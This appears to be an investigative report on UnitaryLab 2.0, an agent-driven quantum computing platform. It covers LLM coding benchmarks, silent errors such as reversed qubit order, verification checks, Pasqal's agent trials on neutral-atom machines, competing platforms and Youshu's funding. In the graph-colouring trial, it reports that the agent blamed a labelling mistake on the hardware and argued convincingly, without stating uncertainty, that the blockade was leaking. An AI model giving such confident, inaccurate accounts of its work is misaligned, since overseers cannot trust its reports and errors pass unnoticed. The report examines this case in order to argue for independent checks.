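| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 60.3% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 64.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

Feedback gave the largest gain, but the experiment overstates how useful it would be in practice. The error messages came from the same benchmark tests that determined the score, so a model that had built the wrong circuit could receive a message that a test had failed and try something else. Nobody has such a test for a new engineering problem, and a simulator alone reports only crashes.

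Giving the models documentation made little difference and sometimes hurt their results. Novo and colleagues got the best results by adding only four excerpts, and adding more made the answers worse. These models were probably trained on plenty of Qiskit code. Their training will have included much less code for UnitaryLab's own kit, so the company's instructions may help more than documentation did in these tests.

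Extra training, or fine-tuning, used to be the best option. It raised the Granite model's score from 20.8% to 46.5%, but newer general models beat that without special training. Feris and colleagues showed that fine-tuning still works very well for a narrow task with unlimited training data.

There doesn't seem to be a controlled comparison between calling library routines and writing out gates. *An LLM System for Autonomous Variational Quantum Circuit Design* (2026) describes a system that picks suitable components from a stored list and then writes a program with them, which should at least keep it to components that exist. Claude Opus 4.6 failed one simple Qiskit task because it tried to load a real component from the wrong part of the library. That program crashed immediately, so a repair loop could probably have fixed it. A wrong gate in a circuit written gate by gate often causes no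 crash, which is a good reason to prefer library calls.

### Errors that leave no trace

A silent error gives a wrong answer without an error message. One simple cause is reading qubits in the wrong order. For example, point 1 on the six-qubit grid is 000001 in binary, but read backwards it becomes 100000, which is point 32.

In the copper rod from earlier, point 1 is about 1.6 cm from a cold end, and its temperature after ten minutes should be about 3°C. An agent that read the qubits backwards would report 52°C, the temperature at the middle of the rod, even though the circuit was correct and the program finished normally. The user might notice the error in a plot of the whole rod, because it would look jagged, but not from a single temperature.

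This mistake is easy to make because Qiskit puts the first qubit at the right-hand end of a measurement result, while PennyLane puts it at the left. UnitaryLab's instructions allow agents to use either in some cases.

A program can also go wrong without anyone editing the circuit. *Autonomous Code Migration for Quantum Programming Languages* (2026) cites a case in which a new version of Qiskit changed how it sampled measurements, so the same circuits gave substantially different results.

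Seefried and colleagues constructed another example from a chain of four magnetic particles. The program has to find the field strength at which a certain quantity peaks. In this small chain, symmetry makes the underlying signal exactly zero, so the computed values are only rounding errors of less than one part in a hundred trillion. The program picks the highest point in this noise and returns a field of 0.10, but the reference answer is 0.60.

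### How errors add up

An agent that does each step well can still fail often. Suppose it has to interpret the request, fill in missing values, choose an algorithm, set its parameters and read the result. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it gets all five right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Real mistakes may not be independent. The overall success rate could be as high as 95% if the same confusing requests caused every failure, or as low as 75% if no two mistakes fell on the same request. The estimate that assumes independence is close to the low end of this range.

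Checks between steps can make the whole sequence much more reliable. If they caught and corrected four out of five mistakes, each step would be right 99% of the time and the whole sequence 95% of the time.

### Checks a platform could run

The most direct check is to solve a small version of the problem, such as the four-point rod from the first section, with an ordinary program. After a tenth of a time unit, the rod's middle temperatures should be 2.80 and 3.54. If the agent has reversed the qubits, the two values will be swapped. A test with a 5% tolerance would miss the swap after one full time unit, when the temperatures are 1.26 and 1.31.

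The platform also repeats the calculation with smaller gaps between grid points to check whether the answer settles. For the middle of the copper rod, grids with 8, 16 and 32 gaps give 52.57°C, 52.24°C and 52.16°C. The answer changes by 0.33 degrees and then by 0.08. With this method, each change should be about a quarter of the one before, so the results are converging at the expected rate.

Physical laws provide a third check. An insulated rod with no heater has to keep the same total heat, and one with cold ends has to lose heat. The platform should choose which rule to apply from the user's request, not from the agent's own setup. Otherwise, an insulated rod will pass the check even when the user asked for cold ends.

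The table applies these checks to five mistakes in the rod problem. It assumes that the ordinary solver uses the agent's setup and grid.

| Mistake | Compare with an ordinary solver | Refine the grid | Check that the rod loses heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits read in reverse | Catches it | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Schrödingerization left out | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Ends insulated instead of cold | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
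| Grid too coarse | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Steel treated as copper | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Reversing the order of the qubits only rearranges the temperatures, so the total heat still looks right. Only a user who can see the platform's assumptions could notice that it assumed the rod was steel.

Ordinary software should run the checks and be able to reject an answer. In *Qubrio* (2026), a system that adapts circuits to particular hardware, language models propose changes, and the system accepts a change only after testing it with fixed verification rules and a simulator. A log like the one Guo and colleagues used would also let the platform confirm that a reported number came from an actual run.

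These checks take little computation for the problems new users are likely to try, since an ordinary computer can solve those problems. For a problem too large for an ordinary computer, the direct comparison would work only on smaller versions, and the platform would have to rely more on the other two checks.

### How much of this applies to UnitaryLab

There doesn't appear to be a published test of UnitaryLab 2.0. None of the evaluations above includes it, and none of their task sets is devoted to Schrödingerization or to differential equations stated in everyday language.

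The product could do better than a general model working alone, because its prepared code removes many chances to write a wrong gate, and a package built around particular algorithms can include instructions for avoiding their usual pitfalls. It could also do worse, because a real user may leave out a detail such as what the rod is made of, whereas benchmark prompts normally specify the task completely so that there is one correct answer.

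The results for general models are most useful for showing where to expect errors. A current leading model will probably handle a standard circuit or a call to a familiar library, but it is much less dependable when it has to formulate a scientific problem and judge whether the output makes sense. Neither the 98.7% score on short Qiskit exercises nor the 13.3% score on particle simulations should be taken as an estimate of UnitaryLab's accuracy.

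Youshu could measure the real success rate without a quantum computer. It would need a few hundred requests in ordinary language, some of them incomplete, and answers that outside specialists had worked out independently. With 200 requests and a true success rate of 95%, the measured rate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true one. That would be precise enough to distinguish a dependable product from one that gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

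## Case trials: similar systems at work

UnitaryLab's agents have to turn a typed request into an explained result, and benchmarks test only parts of that process. The closest published evidence on the whole process comes from trials of other systems. In the best-documented trials, an agent ran experiments on real quantum computers in Canada and Saudi Arabia.

The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computers Aren’t Quite Ready For LLM Vibe Coders, Study Finds* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT's simple circuits worked on IBM's simulator but consistently failed on IBM's hardware, because the model used outdated commands and couldn't debug them. A year later, getting a program to run was no longer the main problem.

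### Pasqal's machines and its agent

Pasqal, a French company, builds quantum computers in which each qubit is a single atom. An atom in its normal state counts as 0, and one in a highly excited "Rydberg" state counts as 1. Exciting one atom with a laser shifts the energy of its neighbours, so the laser can't excite them too. The distance over which this happens is called the blockade radius.

In these trials the programmer chose where the atoms sat and how two laser settings changed over time, and the machines ran no gates. One setting, the Rabi frequency, is how strongly the laser drives the atoms. The other, the detuning, is the difference between the laser's frequency and the frequency that excites an isolated atom.

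Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows*, let an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, use these machines. They added six skills for reading the source, writing the laser sequence, running two kinds of simulation, submitting the job and analysing the data. The agent had to simulate every sequence before running it on the hardware, first without noise and then with the machine's noise.

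The agent also wrote the physical settings, the quantities to measure and the constraints into one file, which the researcher could inspect and change before anything ran. A similar file would let a UnitaryLab user notice if the agent had mistaken a steel rod for a copper one.

*AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码* (2026), a Science and Technology Daily article that relays a report in Nature, covers three tests. Two began with physics papers and one with a Pasqal patent, although the article describes all three as beginning with papers.

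### Repeating a 2019 experiment

The easiest task was to repeat a well-known experiment on a chain of 51 atoms. The researchers asked for a pattern in which every third atom is excited. They knew that FC1, the machine in Canada, couldn't produce it and wanted to see whether the agent would notice.

The pattern needs a blockade radius of at least 2.16 times the spacing between atoms. With the atoms as close as FC1 allows and the laser at its full drive of 2 MHz, the radius is only 1.28 spacings. The radius grows with the sixth root of any reduction in the drive, so making it 1.69 times longer requires a drive about 23 times weaker, or 0.087 MHz. An atom then takes 11.5 microseconds to complete one cycle between its two states, but FC1 stops after 6. The agent concluded that FC1 could produce the simpler pattern, with every second atom excited.

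The researchers then asked the agent to look for that pattern. They also suggested bending the chain into a ring, which has no ends to disturb the pattern, and using the Saudi machine, SA1, as well. The agent worked out a ring of 56 atoms for FC1 and one of 96 for SA1, and it recovered by itself when a machine paused or a job failed. The first jobs were running in less than an hour, and the whole trial required three messages from people.

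The team measured how strongly the state of one atom predicts the state of another some distance away. This correlation faded over a typical distance of 4.2 atoms on both machines, compared with 3.9 in the 2019 experiment. The three sets of data agreed within statistical error at all 20 distances.

This is solid evidence that an agent can operate a real quantum computer, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems. The correct answer had been published seven years earlier, and the researchers supplied the ideas that improved the experiment.

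### The trial that took 43 exchanges

The next task was based on a theory paper about atoms on a triangular grid. The paper predicts three ordered phases, in which a third, a half or two-thirds of the atoms are excited, but it doesn't explain how to produce them on a machine. The agent had to judge which phases FC1 could reach and to prepare the experiments.

The agent again handled the hardware limits well. Each phase needs a particular ratio of detuning to drive, and FC1's maximum detuning is 10 MHz. The one-third phase needs a ratio of 1.22, which is easy at full drive. The half-filled phase needs about 9.5, so the drive has to drop to about 1 MHz, which the agent called marginal. The two-thirds phase needs 17.8, which means a drive below 0.6 MHz. The laser would then have to change so slowly that the atoms would lose their quantum state before it finished.

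The agent went wrong when it chose what to measure. It kept two of the four quantities used in the theory paper. One was a sensible choice, but the other, the mean magnetisation, depends only on how many atoms are excited, so it has the same value for an ordered pattern and a random one with the same number of excited atoms.

The researchers pointed the agent to the staggered magnetisation, which depends on the pattern of excited atoms. The triangular grid divides into three interlocking groups of atoms. Each excited atom contributes an arrow, and the arrows for the three groups point 120° apart. This order parameter is the length of the combined arrow multiplied by 3/N for N atoms. Suppose three of nine atoms are excited. If all three are in the same group, the arrows line up and the result is 3/9 × 3 = 1. If each group has one, the arrows cancel and the result is 0, even though the mean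 magnetisation is the same.

The agent had also ignored how small arrays blur the boundary between phases. The researchers told it to compare two sizes that fit the pattern, and it ran grids of 49 and 100 atoms on FC1, with 300 measurements at each setting. The one-third phase showed up clearly, at roughly half the strength theory predicts for an infinite array. A simulation of the 49-atom grid that included FC1's noise gave about the same values as the machine, so the shortfall doesn't look like another mistake by the agent.

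Getting there took 43 exchanges with the researchers. The code had run without trouble and plotted plausible data, so only someone trained in quantum physics could tell that the agent was measuring the wrong thing.

### Colouring graphs from a patent

The patent describes a way to colour a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them. Linked points must have different colours, and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. The method suits neutral atoms because the blockade keeps linked atoms from both being excited, so the excited atoms in one measurement can share a colour. The method then removes those atoms and repeats with the rest.

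The patent requires throwing out atoms between rounds, which FC1 can't do, so the agent submitted a new job for each round with fewer active sites. It kept three partial colourings in parallel, took 200 measurements per round for each, and used ordinary software to repair readings that broke the rules. It also found a restriction in the cloud service that would have caused late rounds, when few atoms remained, to fail. Dalyac and colleagues describe repeated exchanges with the user but don't count the messages.

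The agent coloured 75 random graphs with between 15 and 80 points. On the ten graphs with 20 points, it used as few colours as a standard program on an ordinary computer. Across all 75, it used an average of 0.84 more colours than the program, and never more than two extra. The trial demonstrated a long job on real hardware, but the quantum machine gave no advantage over the standard program, which takes a fraction of a second.

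At one stage, far too many readings showed linked atoms excited together, because the atom positions and the measured bits were listed in different orders. For example, if atoms A, B and C sit in a row with links only between neighbours, the reading 101 means that A and C are excited, which is allowed. If the program lists the atoms as A, C, B, the same reading appears to show A and B excited, which is not allowed. The agent mistakenly blamed the hardware and argued convincingly that the blockade was leaking.

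This is the same sort of error as reading the qubits of a heated rod backwards. An expert found it by comparing the raw readings with the graph. A platform might catch it automatically by running the same analysis on noise-free simulated data, where such violations should be rare, provided the simulator returns bits in the same order as the machine.

### How far three trials can be trusted

Three of the paper's four authors work at Pasqal. The fourth, Christophe Jurczak, runs the investment firm Quantonation and co-founded Pasqal, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja sama pisze i uruchamia kod na komputerze kwantowym*. All four would gain if agents brought more customers to the machines, so their favourable judgements deserve some caution, but they had little reason to invent the two errors.

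In Quantonation's essay for investors, *Agentic AI and the New Pace of Quantum Application Development* (2026), Jurczak describes taking part from a couch in Dallas and argues that agents handle the "plumbing" while people supply the judgement. That is a fair summary of the trials, but they didn't test what Youshu promises because specialists were correcting the agent.

The trials show that an agent can take a published idea all the way to data from a quantum computer, but not how often it would succeed. If success means finishing without a reported scientific error, the agent succeeded in one of three trials, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. Even three successes would have been compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. These ranges also assume that the tasks were a random sample, but the researchers chose them. The workflow also keeps the researchers' advice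 for later experiments, which is useful but makes it harder to separate the agent's ability from their coaching.

Dalyac and colleagues tried to show wider scope by having another agent sort 633 theory papers. It could classify 526, and it judged 258 of those (49%) suitable for Pasqal's current machines. But the agent used only five rules, such as a limit of 100 atoms and no separate control of individual atoms. None of them covers the detuning range, which ruled out the two-thirds phase in the triangular trial, so the 49% is better read as the share of papers worth a closer look.

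Trials at other laboratories show a similar division between routine work and interpretation. Cao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* that their agents matched expert scientists at calibrating quantum chips. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model completed standard measurements on a qubit at MIT with little help when the signals were clear. When the signals were weak or noisy, it took longer and sometimes needed an experienced researcher. The MIT group now uses agents regularly for this work, which is more persuasive than a single demonstration, though the measurements follow a well-established sequence.

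### When software can check the answer

Agents do much better when a program checks their work. In Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), researchers gave Claude plain-language specifications for eight circuits and an automatic evaluator that checked and scored every design. Working largely on its own, Claude improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

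An evaluator that runs circuits on an ordinary computer can only handle small or special cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a way around this limit. Teams of agents write quantum programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and must prove both that each program meets its specification and what resources it needs to run. The agents reduced the resources needed for quantum arithmetic by a factor of 290 and for a fusion-related simulation by a factor of 11. They also improved simulations for photochemistry and drug metabolism by factors of 8 and 2.5, respectively.

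Youshu could use the same approach for its library of circuits, where a proof would be far more valuable than a few successful runs. This approach wouldn't have prevented the error in the triangular trial, where the agent specified the wrong measurement, because a proof only shows that a program meets its specification.

### Four days' work in one

In the other result from the Nature report, as relayed by Science and Technology Daily, Nouhaila Innan and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi customised Llama, an open model from Meta, to write quantum code. The model can't run the code itself, but it has helped the group finish some four-day jobs in one day.

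That may well be true, and people who use a tool every day can often tell whether it helps. But the account omits how many jobs there were, what they involved, and whether the single day included checking the code. It also has no comparison with a general model such as Claude, and it covers only "some" jobs, presumably the ones that went well.

The missing failures could greatly reduce the average time saved. Suppose a job takes four days by hand and one day when the model works. When the model fails, it wastes a day and someone then does the job by hand, for a total of five days. If the model works half the time, the average is three days, a saving of a quarter instead of three-quarters. If nobody notices a failure, the time saved is worth nothing because the result is wrong.

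PennyCoder, a tool the group described a year earlier (Basit, Shao and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how often failures might happen. It is a small Llama model trained on 3,347 examples of quantum code, and is probably the model in the Nature report or its forerunner. It solved 117 of 264 test tasks, up from 89 before the training. In one example, it had to write a program that learns whether to move left or right. The program chose a direction, but its circuit never received the current position, so the choice couldn't depend on it. The newer version may be better. Its main attraction is that it can run on a group's own computer, which keeps unpublished work private.

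### Other platforms that divide the work

Several companies launched similar systems in the months after UnitaryLab 2.0. The table draws on 张 for QuantaMate OS, Yicai's *移动云推出量子科研智能体* (2026) for China Mobile's system, and Sandle's *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?* (2026) for the software company Haiqu's system.

| System | How it divides the work | Where people decide |
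|---|---|---|
| QuantaMate OS (July 2026) | Separate assistants review the literature, plan the experiment, write the code, submit it to a quantum computer, analyse the data and edit the report | The system asks the researcher to confirm when it judges this necessary |
| AutoLab for Quantum (September 2026) | One agent builds circuits, simulates them with noise, trains quantum neural networks, and finds papers and reproduces their experiments | The announcement lists no approval steps |
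| AgenticOS (October 2026) | Specialised agents cover the stages of a research project | Researchers control the assumptions, the validation and the experimental decisions |

Haiqu's arrangement fits the Pasqal evidence best, because it puts people at the points where Pasqal's agent went wrong. QuantaMate's rule depends on the system detecting that it needs help. Pasqal's agent attributed a labelling mistake to the hardware without indicating any uncertainty, so it might never have requested help under that rule. Review by other agents could catch some of these errors, but agents that share a language model may miss the same ones.

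None of the three companies appears to have published a success rate. 国光量超 has released a demonstration version of QuantaMate and reports that energy and transport projects have become more efficient, but it gives no figures. China Mobile's announcement only lists functions.

The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium announced El Agente Quntur in October 2026. It helps researchers with computational quantum chemistry, which uses ordinary computers to calculate how electrons behave in molecules. It doesn't need qubits, so it has no bearing on which company first put agents in charge of quantum computing.

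### Was it the world's first?

The claim that Kong reports, "world's first agent-driven quantum computing platform", could mean several things, and most of them are wrong.

Other systems accepted ordinary language before UnitaryLab 2.0. Basit and colleagues trace tools that write quantum code back to 2021, when OpenAI's Codex model could produce programs for IBM's Qiskit. In June 2023 Microsoft announced a Copilot for its Azure Quantum service. Users could ask it questions about chemistry or quantum computing, have it write quantum code, and run that code on a simulator in the browser. The user still directed each step, so the Copilot was an assistant rather than an agent.

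Agents were also used in the field before May 2026. Dalyac and colleagues' review of earlier work includes AI-Mandel, a 2025 system whose agent chooses its own research questions in quantum optics and designs experiments to answer them. Conductor Quantum's *The autonomous quantum lab* describes an agent that moved electrons around a quantum chip, measured the signals and plotted the data without human intervention. These were research demonstrations, however, and Youshu could reasonably reply that it was talking about a product.

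The start-up Conductor Quantum had an earlier product, Coda, which Y Combinator presents as quantum computing in natural language. A user types a problem, and Coda builds the circuit, checks the code and runs it on a real quantum computer. Youshu describes its own platform in a very similar way.

Classiq, whose heat-equation example appeared earlier, had also introduced agents by then. According to The Quantum Insider's *Classiq Introduces AI Agent for Quantum Software Development*, the agents work on top of the company's validated modelling software and algorithm library. UnitaryLab's agents similarly rely on prepared tools. Quantum Computing Report lists drug discovery, financial risk and structural analysis among the uses of Classiq's agents. Both Classiq and Youshu are agent-driven, but Classiq is aimed at development teams and Youshu at people who don't write code.

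A claim to be first in China would be easier to defend, but 张's article calls QuantaMate OS the first product in the country to bring a multi-agent system to quantum computing. The article appeared two months after Youshu announced a platform run by agents. Both claims can be true only if UnitaryLab's agents don't work together as QuantaMate's do, and Youshu hasn't published enough about its agents to show whether they do.

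The slogan is most likely to be true if it means that UnitaryLab 2.0 was the first agent-driven platform built mainly to solve differential equations on quantum computers. None of the earlier systems had that focus or used Schrödingerization as its main method. The distinction is real but much smaller than the slogan suggests, since the method came from the founders' own university and few others were building products around it.

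## The record of use: machines, customers and money

The detailed public results on UnitaryLab's methods come from simulators. Jin and Zhang used one for their elastic-wave tests, and Hu and colleagues used one for the heat and advection circuits. Youshu also reports tests on real quantum machines but has released very few details.

Youshu has three hardware partners, according to 投资界. QuantumCTek (国盾量子) builds superconducting machines, Boson Quantum (玻色量子) builds optical ones, and Zhongqi Wuliang (中器无量) uses neutral atoms. The outlet also reports that Youshu has completed 真机联调验证, roughly "joint debugging and verification on real machines", but doesn't specify which of the three took part.

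In Chinese software firms, 联调 is the stage where two teams check that their systems work together. Passing it would mean that UnitaryLab can send a job to the machine and read the result. The result could still be badly wrong, because even a machine so noisy that its output was almost random would pass.

Youshu doesn't appear to have published the equation, qubit count, circuit depth, error or classical check for a test with any of the three partners. 钛媒体 also reports that the company has validated an engineering case with the participation of a Chinese "universal" quantum computer. "Universal" normally means that a machine can run any circuit, which suggests this one isn't Boson Quantum's. But the outlet doesn't name the machine or the engineering problem, and "participation" could mean that ordinary chips did most of the computing.

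### What a documented test looks like

A heat experiment on an IBM machine is an example of what is missing from UnitaryLab's record. *Transient Heat Conduction on Quantum Hardware* (2026) names the machine, the software versions and the physical qubits. The circuits for four, eight and sixteen temperatures used two, three and four qubits, with two, six and nine two-qubit gates respectively. The longest had a depth of 32 (32 successive rounds of gates). The experiment used a variational method, in which an ordinary computer adjusts the settings of a short circuit until its output approximately solves a set of linear equations.

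Schrödingerization needs far longer circuits. Hu and colleagues' largest heat test, which also followed 16 temperatures, needed up to 25,550 two-qubit gates for each of 1,000 time steps. If each gate fails once in 1,000 uses, a circuit with nine gates runs without an error 99% of the time, while one with 25,550 does so about once in 130 billion attempts. Even the shorter version, with three qubits for the extra variable and 1,430 gates per step, would get through one step without an error 24% of the time.

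Even with Jin and Zhang's newer, shorter circuits and a simpler equation, a test of the company's main method on today's machines would almost certainly have to be tiny. The method is meant for fault-tolerant computers, so this isn't a flaw in it, but it means that "verified on a real machine" could describe anything from a two-qubit exercise to a major experimental result.

*Feedback-based quantum optimization with low depth and measurement* (2026) used Tianyan-176, a Chinese cloud machine with a 66-qubit superconducting processor, to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The networks had four, six and eight points, with one qubit per point. After compilation, each layer of the algorithm took about 54, 65 and 87 successive rounds of gates, respectively. The largest problem used eight of the 66 qubits, so a machine's qubit count is a poor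 guide to the size of the problem someone has run on it.

Zhongqi Wuliang's machine is the hardest to assess, because outsiders lack figures for both the hardware and the test. The company began in 2025 as a spin-off from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference it showed a quantum computer that fits into a standard data-centre rack, according to The Quantum Insider's *Shanghai Startup Unveils Data Center-Ready Quantum Computer at WAIC 2026*. It has not disclosed detailed benchmark data for its first machine. It hopes to handle meaningful commercial work within five years but hasn't set out technical milestones. Pasqal's trials showed that neutral atoms can produce good data, but those trials ran laser sequences, whereas UnitaryLab's circuits consist of gates.

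### The optical machine solves a different kind of problem

Boson Quantum is known for coherent Ising machines, which don't run quantum circuits. *Quest for quantum advantage* (2025) describes this design as "not a universal, gate-based architecture". Khosravi, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Coherent Ising Machines*, explain that its inventors intended it mainly for quadratic binary optimization. This means choosing 0 or 1 for each unknown to minimize a formula whose terms each multiply at most two unknowns.

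The machine sends pulses of light around a loop of fibre. Each pulse can settle into one of two opposite phases, which stand for +1 and −1. The machine couples the pulses so that some pairs tend to match and others tend to differ. As it gradually pumps in more energy, the pulses settle into a joint pattern, ideally the one that gives the formula its lowest value.

A heat problem has to be rewritten before it fits. Take one point on a rod between two neighbours held at temperatures of 2 and 4. It settles at the temperature u for which 2u = 2 + 4, so the programmer asks the machine to minimise (2u − 6)². The machine has only two-valued unknowns, so u has to be in binary, as u = x₀ + 2x₁. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, the formula becomes

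36 − 20x₀ − 32x₁ + 16x₀x₁.

The four possible answers, u = 0, 1, 2 and 3, have energies of 36, 16, 4 and 0, so the lowest energy gives the right temperature, 3. The last step replaces each x with (1 + s)/2, where s is +1 or −1, which turns the formula into 14 − 6s₀ − 12s₁ + 4s₀s₁. The term 4s₀s₁ is the coupling between the two pulses. *Solving Large-Scale Parameter Inference in Controllable Nuclear Fusion via Coherent Ising Machines* (2026) uses the same substitution for a problem in fusion research.

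Rewriting the problem for an Ising machine gives up the main attraction of qubits, which is that a few of them can represent positions on a large grid. On a three-dimensional grid with 128 points per side, a gate-based machine needs 21 qubits for position. An Ising machine needs separate pulses for the temperature at each of the 2.1 million points. With ten binary digits per temperature, enough for steps of about a tenth of a degree between 0 and 100, it needs 21 million pulses. Each added dimension multiplies that number by 128.

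Fluid problems are harder still because velocities in a flow multiply one another. Squaring the error then produces products of four unknowns, but the basic machine accepts only products of two. The programmer can replace products with extra unknowns, which makes the problem larger. *Quest for quantum advantage* also cites an experiment that coupled pulses in groups of four.

Coherent Ising machines may not give an exact answer either. *A 16-bit Coherent Ising Machine for One-Dimensional Ring and Cubic Graph Problems* (2016) reports success rates above 99.6% on very small problems but classes the machines as approximate methods. Khosravi and colleagues see more potential in using the light's continuous amplitudes than in restricting each unknown to two values. That would avoid the binary digits, but the machine would still search for a minimum.

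None of this needs Schrödingerization, the company's main method, because an Ising machine has no gates that require unitary steps. If Youshu got a good answer from Boson Quantum's machine this way, that would be evidence for the rewriting and the hardware, but it wouldn't test Schrödingerization.

### How far a simulator can go

Simulators avoid hardware errors, but they run out of memory. The usual kind stores every amplitude, and each takes 16 bytes in double precision. The table assumes eight qubits for the extra variable and includes grids with 64 and 128 points per dimension. Shanghai Jiao Tong University based its speed-up figures on the larger grid.

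| Dimensions | Qubits, 64 points | Memory | Qubits, 128 points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 1.1 gigabytes | 29 | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 5 | 38 | 4.4 terabytes | 43 | 141 terabytes |
| 9 | 62 | 74 exabytes | 71 | 38 zettabytes |

A good laptop can hold the three-dimensional cases. NVIDIA reports that 32 graphics processors can hold 38 qubits. At that rate, the five-dimensional case with 128 points would take 1,024 processors, and the nine-dimensional case about 275 billion. Nobody can run a full simulation that large, so this method can't deliver the trillionfold gain.

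Simulation isn't faster in the smaller cases either. An ordinary solver for the three-dimensional grid stores 2.1 million temperatures in 17 megabytes. The simulator needs about 500 times as much memory because it keeps 256 complex numbers for every grid point, and it must process them again for each gate. A user who wants the temperature of a real object would get it sooner from the ordinary solver.

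Some simulators don't store every amplitude. NVIDIA's *cuQuantum*, a library for simulating circuits on graphics chips, can either store them all or use tensor networks, the compression method from the section on cost. A 62-qubit simulation therefore isn't always impossible, but if one succeeds, an ordinary computer has solved the problem, so the result can't demonstrate a quantum advantage.

UnitarySpark, the desktop workstation, has the same limits when it simulates circuits. 投资界 presents it as a way to begin engineering checks with today's noisy hardware, without waiting for large fault-tolerant machines. The outlet doesn't give the workstation's memory. If it had 128 gigabytes, it could simulate 32 qubits and still have room for other software. Eight of those qubits would go to the extra variable, and the other 24 could represent a three-dimensional grid with 256 points per side, but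 only 16 points per side in five dimensions. That is plenty for teaching and for finding mistakes in a circuit.

### Agreements, trials and benefits

In September 2026 Youshu signed cooperation agreements with six organisations:

- Bank of Shanghai
- GeneScience Pharmaceuticals, a drug company based in Changchun
- a research centre in Hefei for quantum technology in meteorology
- Shanghai Normal University
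- Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications
- the technology company Zanqi (赞奇科技)

According to 投资界, the purpose is to explore uses of quantum computing in real business, and the company's commercial work has reached the stage of "scenario validation". An agreement of this kind shows only that an organisation is interested. Showing a benefit would require a trial on one of the organisation's own problems and a comparison with the results from the software it already uses.

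Bank of Shanghai might test UnitaryLab by pricing an option that depends on five shares, since the platform's library includes the Black–Scholes equation. On a simulator, 16 price levels per share would take 28 qubits and about 4.3 gigabytes of memory. That grid is crude, and the bank could check the price against an ordinary random-sampling program in seconds. A useful comparison would measure the error, running time and cost of both programs on the same data. The centre in Hefei has a harder task, because atmospheric equations are nonlinear.

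No such comparison appears to be public for any of the six, which isn't surprising two or three months after they signed. The case with the universal quantum computer comes closest to a completed trial on an industrial problem, but it can't count as a measured benefit because the problem isn't named.

Version 1.0 had a similar record. Five days after its launch, Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that research teams in China and abroad were actively testing the software and that it had attracted many collaborators. The university didn't name the teams or collaborators, and it described its contacts with makers of industrial simulation software as "initial collaboration and communication".

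Customer stories elsewhere in the field often lack detail too, but some include more. In 2023 NVIDIA described how two named researchers at the chemical company BASF simulated the equivalent of 24 qubits on graphics chips to study NTA, a compound that can remove toxic metals from waste water. The story includes the problem and its size, but no evidence that BASF saved money.

Youshu's most concrete sign of adoption is in teaching. 梁 reports that UnitaryClass had more than ten partner universities when it launched on November 28, 2026. It supplies videos, lesson plans, exercises and sample code, and lets teachers follow how students answer. At the launch, Youshu signed an agreement on training quantum specialists with six universities and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Chongqing institute.

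A teaching platform can be useful to universities even if quantum computers never outperform ordinary ones on heat-flow problems, so this part of the business depends least on the speed-up claims. 梁 doesn't say how many students there are, how often they use a real quantum computer or what they learn.

### Three funding rounds

Youshu raised money three times between June and November 2026. The list of investors in the table comes from 投资界. 中金在线's *酉术量子完成天使轮融资 聚焦量子科学计算平台* (2026) confirms that the company didn't disclose the size of the last round.

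| Round | New investors | Returning investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June (seed) | 元禾原点, 东方富海, 菡源资产 | None | Not reported |
| August | 深创投, 小苗朗程, 启高资本 | 元禾原点, 东方富海, 菡源资产 | Tens of millions of yuan |
| November (angel) | 云启资本, 嘉铭浩春 | 菡源资产, 小苗朗程, 启高资本 | Not disclosed |

Several investors invested again, which is some evidence in the company's favor because investors can ask for documents and demonstrations that the public never sees. It is weak evidence that the agents give correct answers. A venture fund can do well even if most of its companies fail, and the November investors committed their money about two months after the customer agreements, probably too early to learn much from them. The two firms that led the June round aren't on the November list, though early backers often sit out a later round.

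China's latest five-year plan puts quantum technology first among six future industries. In the first half of 2026, 35 Chinese quantum companies announced 47 funding rounds worth at least 6.24 billion yuan in total. The average round was more than 130 million yuan, so Youshu's August round was fairly small.

The company plans to spend the new money on algorithms, better agents, connections to more hardware and further industrial pilots. 钛媒体 gives a similar list that adds UnitarySpark and market expansion.

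投资界's article on the November round, which is favorable to Youshu, describes quantum computing as still at the stage of proving principles and demonstrating applications. According to the article, the sign of commercial readiness will be a verifiable quantum advantage on a problem of practical value, not the number of qubits. Youshu hasn't yet published such a result, and by the article's account neither has the rest of the industry.

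Jin Yirong, who founded a company that makes control systems for quantum computers, also expects useful error correction to take about five more years, according to 虎嗅网's *超导量子计算金贻荣：一台量子计算机，60%的成本花在了"测控"上* (2026). The company had revenue of 31 million yuan in 2025, all from selling control systems. Youshu doesn't appear to have released revenue figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of its partners pay.

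### Who uses it

Youshu is pursuing institutional customers, although Kong's headline refers to "everyday users" and Zhang promises a technology for everyone. 投资界 divides these institutions into universities and research institutes, makers of quantum hardware, and companies in fields such as finance, cars, drugs and aerospace.

Youshu plans joint development with the companies, which probably means that its specialists will work alongside theirs. That is a sensible way to begin, but a good result would show little about what an untrained person could do alone. UnitaryClass doesn't show this either, because its courses teach students about qubits and how to draw circuits, and have them write code. UnitaryLab 2.0 is supposed to make that training unnecessary.

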